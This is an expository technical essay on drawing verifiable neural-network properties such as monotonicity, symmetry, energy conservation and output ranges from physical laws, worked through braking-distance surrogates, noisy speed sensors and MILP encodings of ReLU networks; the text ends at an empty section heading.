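# Physical laws and domain knowledge as sources of verifiable neural network properties

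## What it means to take a network property from physics

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove statements about trained neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets so that the function's outputs match a large collection of examples. Engineers use networks to estimate physical quantities, such as the distance an aircraft needs to stop, and to steer machines. A wrong output in these uses can hurt people, and a network with a good average score on test examples can still be wrong on some inputs. A proof would cover every input in a stated range, including those nobody tested.

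A proof about a network needs a statement to prove, and training does not produce one. Physics and engineering knowledge are one source of such statements. For example, a faster car needs more road to stop, whatever the training examples contain, so a network that predicts stopping distances should predict a longer distance for a higher speed. This property is precise enough for a program to check.

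### Why there is nothing to check at first

In ordinary safety-critical software, people write the requirements, then write the program, then check the program against the requirements. Vidot (2022), in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a doctoral thesis from a joint project with Airbus, describes how training disrupts this order, because part of the requirements is now contained in the data and nobody writes it down. Vidot gives the example of a pedestrian detector, for which no one has defined "a pedestrian". Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, makes the same point about a classifier of animal pictures. It is very hard to write down exactly which images show a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need the network. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem.

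Finding properties to verify is an old problem by the field's standards. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asked what a specification for a learned module could look like. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) ranks finding properties among the hardest problems in verification and calls it the least discussed. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), a study of an airborne wildfire detector, still treats it as a central challenge.

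*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) recommends partial specifications, which are conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for a system to be correct. One of its examples is a limit on the steering angle that a driving network may output. Nearly all properties from physics are partial specifications. A network that satisfies one may still be useless, but a violation shows that the network is faulty, provided that the property itself is right.

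The running example is an estimator of aircraft stopping distance, based on inputs such as speed, weight, brake condition and whether the runway is dry or wet. Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, explains why Airbus would want a network for this. Airbus engineers have physical models of braking that the authorities accept, but these models need too much memory and computing time to run on board. A surrogate is a small network trained to imitate a trusted but slow model or a large lookup table. Here it would help warn a crew that the runway ahead is too short, and Ducoffe's slides mention a Boeing that overran the runway at Montpellier in September 2022.

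Correct behavior is easier to specify for a surrogate than for a pedestrian detector, because the surrogate can be compared with a reference function. But Ducoffe treats that reference as a black box, which an engineer can evaluate at any chosen point but cannot give to a verifier as a formula. Properties that refer only to the network are therefore still useful, since a verifier can check them without the reference.

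### What a verifier takes in and what it gives back

A network is a function f from a list of numbers to a list of numbers. Each of its layers multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple "activation" function. A ReLU network uses the activation max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, though some layers may leave all numbers unchanged. The whole function is then made of flat pieces that meet at creases, which makes it possible to reason about it exactly.

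Bollig gives two ReLU networks, each with two inputs and three hidden neurons. One computes the maximum of its inputs exactly, using the identity max(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂. The other has the same shape but untidy weights, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. It gives 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9), and 92.79 for (4, 93). Anyone who tested it on such inputs would reasonably conclude that it approximates the maximum. The maximum of two numbers never falls when one of them rises, but calculating the output by hand from Bollig's weights gives 92.74 for (14, 93), slightly less than for (4, 93). This violation is far too small to show up in an accuracy figure.

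To state such a thing for a verifier, one first fixes an input domain, the set of inputs over which the property should hold: say, all speeds from 30 to 80 metres per second, a range of weights, and both runway states. The property then has the form that Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give for the whole field:

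for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds,

where X is the input domain and ψ is a condition on the output. A network-level property, in the sense used here, is any statement of this general kind that mentions only the network's inputs and outputs, and it may mention more than one input at a time.

A verifier usually searches for an input in X that breaks the condition. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample, and if it shows that none exists, the property is proved. It may also run out of time, which leaves the question open. Vorobyov and Ilyushin add that faster methods, which only compute loose bounds on the output, can also finish with "unknown", which for the user is much like a timeout. Bollig proves that for ReLU networks an algorithm can always settle properties built from linear inequalities, given enough time, but the known complete methods take exponential time in the worst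 case.

By contrast, Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that a test checks one input vector and not the set it came from. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, makes the same point about simulated flights, which can cover only a finite number of encounters. For example, a tester who compares each output of Bollig's small network with the true maximum sees only small errors and has no reason to compare two outputs with each other.

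### Robustness, the usual property

Most verification research concerns local robustness, a property that requires hardly any knowledge of the domain. A network is locally robust if small changes to a given input do not change its decision. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this as a requirement that the network assign any x within a distance ε of an input c to the same class as c. This became the standard property to verify because a researcher can take any picture from a data set, define a small region around it and start the verifier.

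The weakness is that the data points determine where the guarantee applies. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this approach "data-as-specification" and argues that every method built on it inherits the limitation, however good the verifier. The experience report *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) similarly finds that verification mostly stays local to the available data and gives no real guarantee for unseen inputs, because it is difficult to say which larger region the property should cover for all but simple problems with few inputs. Stopping distance is close to one of those simple problems. Its inputs are a few quantities with units and known limits, so an engineer can write the domain down.

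Robustness would also miss the kind of error that physics rules out. For an estimator, which has no classes, robustness naturally means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Bollig's second network easily meets this condition at (4, 93), where raising the first input by ten changes the output by about 0.05, even though the output moves in the wrong direction.

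As an alternative to physical laws, *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* both build the specification from the network's own activation patterns (which neurons switch on for which inputs). This allows proofs over much wider regions than a small ball around a data point. But unlike a law of physics, such a specification comes from the network being verified, so if training has gone wrong in some systematic way, it is hard to see why the activation patterns would reveal it.

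### Four families of properties

**Monotonicity** means that raising one input, with the others fixed, never moves the output in the wrong direction. For example, a car needs more road to stop at a higher speed. Vidot, who calls the property "monotony", defines it over pairs of inputs. If x₁ and x₂ agree on everything except some chosen features, and those features are no greater in x₁ than in x₂, then f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂). This definition requires an order but not a slope, so it also covers features such as runway condition. One can require that a wet runway never gives a shorter distance than a dry one at the same speed and weight. Outside physics, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises.

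**Symmetry** means that transforming the input in a stated way either leaves the output unchanged or transforms it in a corresponding way. A driver who turns the wheel ten degrees left for a bend should turn it ten degrees right for the mirror image of that bend. For functions that take a list of inputs, Bollig defines a function as invariant if f(π(x)) = f(x) for every reordering π, and equivariant if f(π(x)) = π(f(x)). For the stopping-distance estimator, one might require the same estimate for a failed brake on the left wing as for the same failure on the right, provided that the aircraft is symmetrical and there is no crosswind.

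**Conservation** means that some quantity balances to within a stated tolerance. For example, the water in a bathtub is the water that ran in minus the water that drained out. When an aircraft lands, the kinetic energy it loses goes mostly into the brakes and the air. A network can satisfy or violate such a balance only if its inputs and outputs include all the terms. The estimator in the running example outputs only a distance, which leaves no balance to check, so a conservation property would be desirable but cannot be stated for it.

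A **plausible output range** is the range of outputs allowed by physics or by the limits of the equipment. For example, water boiling in an open pot is not at 300 °C, even if a thermometer shows that temperature. A stopping distance is never negative, or shorter than the hardest possible braking allows at a given speed.

Running a network once is enough to check whether it satisfies a range or balance constraint at a given input. Monotonicity and symmetry compare two inputs, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs. Neither 92.79 nor 92.74 is an alarming output for Bollig's network, and the fault appears only when the two are compared. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls specifications that link several runs of a network "relational". Verifiers can handle them, typically by working on two copies of the network at once.

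It is not clear that the comparison makes verification harder. Vidot reports that people in the field consider monotonicity harder to verify than robustness because it covers the whole domain rather than a small neighbourhood. Yet *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that, for an arbitrary network, checking monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying robustness. The two claims are compatible if the proof is read as describing the worst case and Vidot's remark as describing the typical one. A tiny region around one image crosses few of the boundaries between the function's linear pieces, while a whole flight envelope may cross many.

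### From a law to a hazard

Suppose a verifier has proved that the estimator's output never falls as speed rises. It is tempting to say that the estimator now respects physics and that landings are safer for it. Four different claims lie along that path:

1. *A law about the world.* An aircraft that touches down faster carries more energy, and the same brakes need more runway to take it away.
2. *A claim about the ideal function.* The ideal function gives the right distance for exactly the inputs that the network receives. With weight, brakes and runway state fixed, it never falls as speed rises.
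3. *A proved claim about the trained network.* Over the stated domain, the network's output never falls as speed rises.
4. *A claim about the hazard.* Because of this, the crew is less likely to end up in an aircraft that cannot stop on the runway.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. Here, the hazard is that the aircraft can no longer stop within the remaining runway, and the accident that follows is the overrun. None of the four claims implies the next.

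The law can hold while the claim about the ideal function fails, because the law assumes "everything else equal" and the network's inputs may leave out something relevant. The ideal function can also be monotone while the network is not, which is what verifiers check for. A proof that covers speeds up to 80 metres per second does not apply at 81. Proofs also usually treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the aircraft computer works with rounded ones. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that Ducoffe describes as widely used in SCADE, a tool for writing avionics software. Its formula is x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases on the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a number just above 15. A difference that small would not cause a runway overrun, but it makes the property false for the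 running code, and Manino and colleagues warn that rounding differences in whole networks are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs.

A network can satisfy a physical property and still be unsafe, which is easy to overlook. If 300 metres were subtracted from every output of a monotone stopping-distance estimator, it would remain monotone but tell crews that they can stop when they cannot. Ducoffe defines safety for this surrogate as over-estimating the reference distance, and lists monotonicity as a separate requirement. In Ducoffe's tests, a network trained in the usual way was accurate on average but failed to over-estimate in about 55% of cases. The distinction matters all the more because Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, expect that future aviation rules may require formal verification of monotonicity.

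A physical property can also concern behaviour over time. The estimator's output goes to an alert, the crew or an automatic system reacts, the aircraft slows, and the estimator receives a new speed. The network and the physical system it acts on form a closed loop. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) studies a simple example, in which a network estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft has strayed from the runway's centreline and a handwritten controller steers it back. The safety requirement limits how far the aircraft strays at any moment, rather than limiting the network's output. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains that network verifiers give guarantees for a single instant, so guarantees over time also need a model of the dynamics. Those guarantees then depend on the model's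 assumptions. Julian proves collision-avoidance networks safe for aircraft that manoeuvre within certain bounds, and finds that looser bounds can allow unsafe encounters even if the network is unchanged.

A network can also violate a property without creating a hazard. Vidot argues that certification should allow for this because safety belongs to the system rather than the algorithm inside it. For example, if engineers know where in the input domain the estimator is not monotone, they can use a simpler, trusted function there.

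## Deriving properties on paper, and where the derivation fails

An engineer can work out much about the ideal function before any network exists. The engineer usually writes down a simple physical model, checks how its output changes with each input, and keeps the conclusions that would still hold if the model were slightly wrong. A braking car is a convenient first example because its model fits on one line.

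### One formula, several properties

A driver sees an obstacle and takes t seconds to react. The car keeps its speed v during that time, so it covers v·t metres. Then the driver brakes. The car has kinetic energy ½mv², where m is its mass, and the tyres can push back with a force of at most μmg, where g is gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the friction coefficient, a number for how well the tyres grip. The braking force times the braking distance has to equal the kinetic energy, which gives v²/(2μg), and the mass cancels. The total is

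d = v·t + v²/(2μg).

LibreTexts' *Sight Distance*, a teaching text for road designers, splits the distance into the same two parts and names the simplification behind the second one: only the friction of skidding tyres slows the vehicle. Some values:

| Speed v | Reaction time t | Friction μ | Stopping distance d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 1 s | 0.7 | 49.1 m |
| 30 m/s | 1 s | 0.7 | 95.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 1 s | 0.4 | 71.0 m |

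The signs of the partial derivatives of d give its monotonicity properties. For a moving car, the derivative with respect to speed v is t + v/(μg), which is positive. The derivative with respect to reaction time t is v, also positive, and the derivative with respect to grip μ is −v²/(2μ²g), which is negative. So the distance rises with speed and reaction time and falls with grip.

The slope in v has a size as well as a sign. With t = 1 s and μ = 0.7, each extra metre per second adds 3.9 m to the stopping distance at 20 m/s and 5.4 m at 30 m/s. A network whose output rose by only one centimetre between those speeds would be monotone but useless, since the formula gives a rise of 46.4 m. An engineer who is sure that μ never exceeds 1 could also require that, above 20 m/s and with t = 1 s, the output rise by at least 3 m for each extra metre per second. This property is stronger, but it depends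 more on the accuracy of the physical model. Air resistance, for example, would make the true slope a little smaller without changing its sign.

The formula also yields a plausible output range. Because d falls as μ rises, the largest possible μ gives a floor:

d ≥ v·t + v²/(2μ_max·g).

With μ_max = 1 and t = 1 s, the floor is 40.4 m at 20 m/s and 75.9 m at 30 m/s. An estimator that always output 60 m would satisfy all three monotonicity properties but fall below the floor at 30 m/s. The floor holds only if the tyres do all the braking, the road is level and no aerodynamic force presses the car down. An aircraft with reverse thrust can stop in a shorter distance, and so can a racing car whose wings push it onto the track.

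### A mirror, an energy balance and a steering limit

Two vehicles meeting on a flat, open plane illustrate how to derive a symmetry property. The first is at the origin and faces along the x-axis, so y is the distance to its left. The second is at (x, y) and has heading ψ. Each vehicle moves in the direction it faces, and its heading changes at a turn rate ω, positive for a left turn. Reflecting the scene changes the signs of y, ψ and ω. The equations of motion keep their form, so the mirror image of any possible encounter is also possible, and the distance between the vehicles is the same in both at every moment.

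An estimate c of how close the vehicles will come should therefore be invariant, so c(x, −y, −ψ) = c(x, y, ψ), and a steering command ω should be equivariant, so ω(x, −y, −ψ) = −ω(x, y, ψ). To check the invariance, suppose the second vehicle starts 100 m ahead of the first and 30 m to its left, and that relative to the first it closes at 10 m/s and drifts right at 2 m/s. The two come within 9.8 m of each other after about ten seconds. The distance is the same if the second vehicle starts 30 m to the right and drifts left at the same speed.

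For a conservation property, suppose a network receives a car's mass and its speeds before and after braking, v₀ and v₁, and estimates Q, the heat that braking produces. Energy conservation gives

½m(v₀² − v₁²) = Q + L,

where L is the energy lost to the air and to the rolling of the tyres. A car of 1,500 kg that slows from 30 to 20 m/s gives up 375 kJ. With μ = 0.7 this takes about 36 m, and over that distance the air takes at most 14 kJ or so from an ordinary car and rolling resistance about 5 kJ. The property could then require L to lie between 0 and 20 kJ, which puts Q between 355 and 375 kJ. An output of 380 kJ would mean that the brakes had produced energy from nothing.

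Without the loss term, the property becomes an equation that no real car satisfies, so a correct network would fail. If the loss is capped at 200 kJ, almost any network would pass. Even a 20 kJ cap is right only for hard braking, because a gentle stop covers more distance and loses more energy to air resistance.

Ranges can also come from the limits of the machine that carries out the command. Suppose a car's front wheels turn at most 35° either way and at most 20° per second, and a network sends a new steering angle ten times a second. From a current angle δ, the wheels can reach only angles between δ − 2° and δ + 2° before the next command, within the 35° limit. At δ = 34° the plausible range is 32° to 35°. This range depends on an input, δ, and may still be far too wide, because a network could stay within it at every step and steer the car into a skid. At 20 m/s with a friction coefficient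 μ of 0.7, the tyres cannot hold a curve tighter than about 58 m in radius. For a car with 2.7 m between its axles, that radius corresponds to a wheel angle of only 2.7°.

### How far to trust each source

Some of these derivations are much more certain than others. Energy conservation and the geometry of reflection are exact laws. If a network violates a correctly stated energy balance, the network is wrong, and there is no need to consult the data. But the balance may be misstated, because the 20 kJ cap in the example is an estimate even though the law is exact.

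Friction is an empirical regularity. The coefficient μ is measured, and nothing in mechanics fixes it at 0.7. It also varies with speed. In older American design tables, it falls from 0.40 at 20 mph to 0.28 at 70 mph. This variation preserves monotonicity, because weaker grip at higher speed makes the distance rise even faster, but it changes the slope. The claim that a wet surface grips less than a dry one is also an empirical regularity, as is the ranking of brake conditions from normal to released that Vidot takes from system experts. Such statements are usually right, but an engineer should examine a counterexample before blaming the network.

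Design conventions are even weaker as claims about the world. *Sight Distance*, from the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT), computes stopping distances for road design with a reaction time of 2.5 s and a fixed deceleration of 11.2 ft/s², or 3.4 m/s². At 20 m/s this gives about 109 m, more than twice the 49.1 m in the table above. The design distance is deliberately long because road designers want a curve to be safe for drivers who react slowly too. According to the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), 2.5 s is longer than at least 90% of drivers need, and normal reaction times run from about 0.75 to 1.5 s. But if someone used these distances as a lower bound on a network's output, a network trained on measured stops would violate it nearly everywhere.

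Committees also revise conventions. FHWA's *Elements of Design* records that the braking formula switched from a friction factor to the fixed deceleration. A regulator can still require a network to follow a convention, but a violation then shows noncompliance rather than an error about physics.

A surrogate falls somewhere between these cases because it should match another model. To bound the Airbus braking model from above, Ducoffe assumes that the model's braking distance rises with speed. This is very plausible but hard to prove for a black box.

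### Comparisons that no vehicle can make

Every monotonicity property contains the phrase "with the others fixed". Sometimes the others cannot stay fixed.

Suppose a braking network takes speed, mass and kinetic energy as inputs. An engineer might include the energy because it is close to what the brakes have to absorb. A 1,500 kg car at 20 m/s has 300 kJ of kinetic energy. To check monotonicity in speed, a verifier raises the speed to 30 m/s and leaves the mass at 1,500 kg and the energy at 300 kJ. But the car would have 675 kJ at that speed, so the second input is physically impossible. The training data contain nothing like it, and the network's output there is more or less arbitrary. A counterexample at such a point is not evidence of a fault, and an engineer who retrains the network to remove it is fixing a problem that cannot occur.

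If the network receives speed and energy but not mass, speed can be raised while energy stays constant, but this means the car is lighter. If the brakes supply a fixed force, the braking distance is energy divided by force, so it does not change. One would have expected a steep rise from the formula d = v·t + v²/(2μg).

Counts have the same problem. If a vehicle has four brakes, and one input is the number of normal brakes and another is the number of degraded ones, neither number can change alone. The network in Vidot's study has ten linked brake inputs, with only 225 feasible combinations. The remedy there is to compare whole brake states: one state is worse than another if no brake is in better condition and at least one is in worse condition. Some pairs then have no order, such as two slightly degraded brakes compared with one normal brake and one badly degraded brake, and the property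 does not cover them. The kinetic-energy example is easier to fix, because one can drop the redundant input or recompute it whenever the speed changes.

### Inputs that the network never receives

The formula for d has three inputs besides gravity, but a real stop also depends on other factors, such as slope. TxDOT's version of the braking formula adds or subtracts the road's gradient G. In the notation used here, μ becomes μ + G uphill and μ − G downhill. At 20 m/s with μ = 0.7, the braking part is 27.2 m up a 5% gradient and 31.4 m down one, against 29.1 m on the level. If a network does not receive the gradient, its predictions will be a few metres off in both directions, but on average the distance will still rise with speed.

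An omitted variable causes serious problems when it is correlated with an input. Suppose a network predicts stopping distance from speed alone and is trained on data from ordinary driving. Most cars in the data that travel at 10 m/s do so because the road is icy (μ = 0.1), and they need 61.0 m to stop. Most cars at 20 m/s are on dry road and need 49.1 m. The best prediction from speed alone therefore falls as speed rises, even though a faster car needs more distance on any given road.

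Whether the network is wrong depends on how it is used. If it is used only to predict the stopping distances of passing cars, the falling curve is correct and the monotonicity property is a mistake. If a driver or controller uses it to decide whether to speed up, the falling curve is dangerous, because speeding up does not remove the ice. Accuracy on the test data cannot be used to tell these cases apart. For the second use, the network needs friction as an input, and the property is valid again when friction is held fixed.

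### Broken mirrors and open systems

If two vehicles meet exactly head-on, mirror symmetry makes them drive straight toward each other. In this case y = 0 and ψ = 180°, so the reflected scene is identical to the original. Equivariance then requires ω = −ω, so the turn rate must be zero. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so its output must also stay near zero in nearly head-on encounters unless it changes very steeply.

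Rules of the air and of the sea avoid this by requiring both craft to turn right when they meet head-on, which deliberately breaks the symmetry. A continuous command that turns right for some encounters and left for others must still pass through zero somewhere, but the rule moves that point to encounters where the other craft is far enough to one side that going straight is safe. A good network trained under such a rule should therefore violate the mirror property. Collision-avoidance networks that score a short list of manoeuvres don't have to output zero, but a perfectly symmetric one would score left and right equally in a head-on encounter, and something else would have to break the tie.

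Wind can break the mirror symmetry when it moves one object and not the other. Two aircraft in the same steady wind drift together, so their relative motion stays symmetric as long as the network works with headings and airspeeds. When a drone passes a mast, the wind moves only the drone. A crosswind from the left pushes the drone towards the mast if it passes to the left of the mast, and away from it if it passes to the right. Making the wind an input and reflecting it along with everything else restores the symmetry. If the network does not receive the wind, and the wind at that site usually blows from one side, the best commands are asymmetric and the simple mirror property is false.

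Conservation properties fail in a similar way when energy or mass crosses a boundary that the derivation treated as closed. On a 5% downhill slope, the car from the energy balance takes about 39 m to slow from 30 to 20 m/s. It descends nearly 2 m over that distance, and gravity adds roughly 29 kJ, so braking produces more than 375 kJ of heat. A network that predicts this correctly would fail the property because it would appear to create energy. The same happens if the driver keeps a foot on the accelerator. Widening the tolerance to 50 kJ in both directions would remove the false alarm, but it would also make the property much worse at detecting wrong outputs on a level road. Adding the missing term is better, if it can be computed from the network's inputs.

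### When the input is a reading

So far every input has been a true quantity, such as the car's actual speed or the road's actual grip, but networks in real machines receive noisy sensor readings. A law about the true quantity does not necessarily hold for the best estimate from those readings, even when the law is exact and includes every relevant variable.

This example and its numbers are invented. Before any sensor reading, a car's true speed has a normal distribution with mean 20 m/s and standard deviation 2 m/s (the prior). With probability 0.9 the sensor works, and its reading is the true speed plus normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s. With probability 0.1 it is faulty and returns a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 60 m/s, regardless of the true speed. A network has to estimate the true speed from one reading x.

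If the sensor is known to work, the best estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the reading. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives this standard formula for a normal prior with normal noise. The weight on the reading is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and noise variances, here 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the estimate is 4 + 0.8x, which rises steadily with x. If the sensor is known to be faulty, the reading carries no information and the best estimate is the prior mean, 20.

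The reading alone does not determine whether the sensor works, so the best estimate averages the estimates for the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. Take x = 24. A working sensor produces readings with mean 20 and variance 5, so its density at 24 is 0.036. Multiplied by 0.9, this gives 0.0324. A faulty sensor has density 1/60, which multiplied by 0.1 gives 0.0017. The probability that the sensor works is therefore 0.0324/(0.0324 + 0.0017), or about 95%, and the estimate is 0.95 × 23.2 + 0.05 × 20, or about 23.0. At x = 40 the sensor is almost certainly faulty, so the estimate returns to 20.0.

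| Reading (m/s) | Probability that the sensor works | Best estimate of speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 20.0 |
| 22 | 98% | 21.6 |
| 24 | 95% | 23.0 |
| 25.5 | 82% | 23.6 |
| 27 | 42% | 22.3 |
| 28 | 14% | 20.9 |
| 30 | 0.4% | 20.0 |
| 40 | practically 0 | 20.0 |

The estimator with the smallest average squared error rises, peaks near a reading of 25.5, and then falls. Most networks of this kind are trained to minimize that error, so a network that learned its task well would have roughly this shape. A verifier checking monotonicity would return 24 and 40 as a genuine counterexample, but the mistake would be in the property, not the network.

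Forcing the network to be monotone anyway would make it overstate the speed when a faulty reading is high, which is at least cautious, but also understate it when a faulty reading is low. A monotone estimator that gives 23 for a reading of 24 must give at least 23 for a faulty reading of 40, which at μ = 0.7 and t = 1 s adds about 12 m to the predicted stopping distance. The example is symmetric around 20, so a reading of 16 gives a best estimate of 17.0, and a monotone estimator that is accurate there must give 17.0 or less for a faulty reading of 5. The car is most likely doing about 20, so the predicted stopping distance would be about 11 m too short.

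### Milgrom's condition

Statisticians and economists have known for a long time when a higher reading can be trusted to mean a higher value. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives the condition in a form that fits this problem, although his examples are share prices and bonuses. Write f(x | θ) for the probability density of a reading x when the true value is θ. The densities have the strict monotone likelihood ratio property if, for every pair of readings x > y and every pair of true values θ > θ′,

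f(x | θ) / f(x | θ′) > f(y | θ) / f(y | θ′).

The condition means that a higher reading is stronger evidence for the higher of two true values. Without faults, the sensor in the example meets it. For true speeds of 24 and 20, the likelihood ratio is e^(4x − 88), which always grows with the reading x. With faults, the ratio is about 202 at a reading of 24 but 1 at a reading of 40, because a fault is equally likely to produce that reading at either speed. The condition fails because the ratio falls as the reading rises from 24 to 40.

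Milgrom proves that the condition holds exactly when a higher reading is "better news" for every prior that leaves some uncertainty. This means that the expected value of every increasing function of θ is higher after the higher reading, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. The result therefore covers more than the average speed. Stopping distance is an increasing function of speed when t and μ are fixed, so under Milgrom's condition the best estimate of stopping distance also rises with the speed reading. The weak version of the condition, with ≥ in place of >, is enough for a property that only requires the output never to fall as the reading rises. The argument still needs t and μ either to be independent of the speed and the reading or to be inputs themselves, and drivers who slow down on ice would violate the independence assumption.

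For noise that adds to the true value, the likelihood ratio property holds if and only if the noise density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards (*Log-concave functions and transformations thereof*, 2025). This condition is easier to check than every pair of readings and values. The logarithm of a normal density is a downward parabola, so normal noise has the property. A mixture of mostly small errors and a few very large ones does not, because the logarithm of its density drops steeply near the centre and then flattens out.

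Log-concave noise also helps engineers who want a cautious estimate instead of an average, such as a speed that the car exceeds in only 5% of cases. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) proves that such quantiles never fall as the reading rises, whatever the prior. The proof compares the posterior densities of θ after a low and a high reading. The ratio of the high-reading density to the low-reading density rises with θ, and both densities have total area 1, so the high-reading curve starts below the other, crosses it once and stays above. The higher reading therefore moves probability only from lower values of θ to higher ones.

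A higher reading can lower the best estimate even when the noise density has a single peak. Heinsalu (2019) gives an example in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*. The true value lies between 0 and 1, and the noise lies between 0 and 2. The noise density falls in a straight line from 1 to 1/3 over the first half of its range and stays at 1/3 over the second half. A reading of 2 can only come from the flat part, so it carries no information about the true value. A reading of 1 comes from the sloping part, which makes higher true values more likely. If all true values are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is 0.58 after a reading of 1 and 0.50 after a reading of 2.

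Heinsalu is mainly interested in screening, where people act on every reading above a threshold. The paper strengthens an earlier result by Lagziel and Lehrer, that raising the threshold can lower the average quality of what passes. With the faulty speed sensor, cars with readings above 24 have an average true speed of 21.4 m/s, while cars with readings above 30 average 20.0. An engineer who raised an alarm's threshold to catch only the fastest cars would mostly catch faulty readings.

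Milgrom's condition is sufficient for any prior, but a sensor that fails it may still be harmless for a particular prior. Chambers and Healy (2011), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior*, restate the converse, that if the strict condition fails, there is some prior and some pair of readings for which the higher reading is not better news. They also show that for any uncertain prior with a bounded range, some sensor produces a reversal. Knowing that a car's speed must lie between 0 and 60 m/s therefore doesn't rule out a reversal, and the engineer has to look at how the sensor errs.

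There are at least three ways to keep a valid property for the faulty sensor. The first is to restrict the input domain to readings between 15 and 25, where the best estimate rises with the reading throughout. The second is to detect faults before the network and pass on only readings from a working sensor, though the guarantee then depends partly on the detector. The third is to check that the estimate lies between the prior mean, 20, and the reading. *Updating Toward the Signal*, by Chambers and Healy, shows that the best estimate lies in this range whenever the prior and the noise are both symmetric with a single peak. The faulty sensor does not quite meet this condition, since its faulty readings do not depend on the true speed, but its best estimate is a weighted average of 20 and the reading, so it always lies between them. The plausible output range therefore depends on the input.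 For a reading of 40, any estimate from 20 to 40 is acceptable, and an estimate of 45 or 15 is an error in the network.

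## How each property becomes a question a verifier can answer

The rule that a speed estimate must lie between 20 m/s and the sensor reading is easy to give to a verifier. If f(x) is the network's estimate for a reading x from 20 to 60 m/s, the rule consists of two linear inequalities, 20 ≤ f(x) and f(x) ≤ x. Both concern a single run of the network. Monotonicity takes more work because it compares two runs. An energy balance contains squares, which most verifiers do not accept.

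The differences are easiest to see on a network small enough to check by hand. Suppose it estimates a stopping distance from a speed v, in made-up units:

f(v) = ReLU(2v − 1) − ReLU(3v − 4.5).

The first neuron switches on at v = 0.5 and the second at v = 1.5. The output is therefore 0 up to v = 0.5, then 2v − 1 up to v = 1.5, and 3.5 − v after that.

| v | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
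| f(v) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The output never falls on [0, 1.5], so monotonicity holds there. It fails on [0, 3].

### Output ranges, and the constraints for one ReLU

To prove that f(v) ≤ 2 on [0, 3], a verifier looks for a speed in that range with an output above 2. It can also compute the maximum of f over the range and compare it with the bound. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018) describes this conversion. The maximum is 2, at v = 1.5, so the property holds. With a bound of 1.9, the verifier would return v = 1.5 as a counterexample.

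Many verifiers do this with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). A MILP solver looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, where some of the numbers have to be integers. A ReLU is not linear, but it is linear on each side of its crease, and an integer can record the side. Let z be the number that enters the neuron and y the number that leaves it. Let M be at least as large as z and −z can get anywhere in the domain. Vidot uses these constraints:

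y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ M·a, y ≤ z + M·(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a = 1, the neuron is on, and the second and fourth inequalities force y = z. If a = 0, the neuron is off, and the first and third force y = 0. The whole network needs one such group for each hidden neuron, plus linear equations for the weights.

For the second neuron of the toy network on [0, 3], z runs from −4.5 to 4.5, so M = 4.5 is enough. At v = 2, z is 1.5. Setting a = 0 would require both y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1.5, so the solver has to set a = 1, which gives y = 1.5.

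If M is too small, the constraints exclude inputs that can occur. With M = 1 for the second neuron, only speeds between about 1.17 and 1.83 satisfy them, and the solver would wrongly conclude that f(v) ≥ 1.3 on [0, 3], even though f(3) = 0.5. If M is too large, the proof is still valid but takes longer to find. Solvers first let a take fractional values to get a quick bound, and split the problem into a = 0 and a = 1 only where that bound is too loose. A larger M loosens the bound. At z = 0 the correct y is 0, but with a = ½ the constraints allow any y up to M/2, which is 2.25 for M = 4.5 and 50 for M = 100. Vidot lists tighter values of M as a possible improvement.

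Some physical limits are curved. For example, the lower limit on a car's stopping distance, v·t + v²/(2μ_max·g), contains v². An engineer can replace the curve with straight segments that join points on it. The segments lie slightly above the curve, so a network whose outputs stay above them also satisfies the original limit. With μ_max = 1, segments 10 m/s wide raise the limit by at most 1.3 m, and segments 2 m/s wide raise it by at most about 5 cm. The new property is slightly too strict, so a network whose outputs are barely above the original limit could fail it.

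### Monotonicity from the slope

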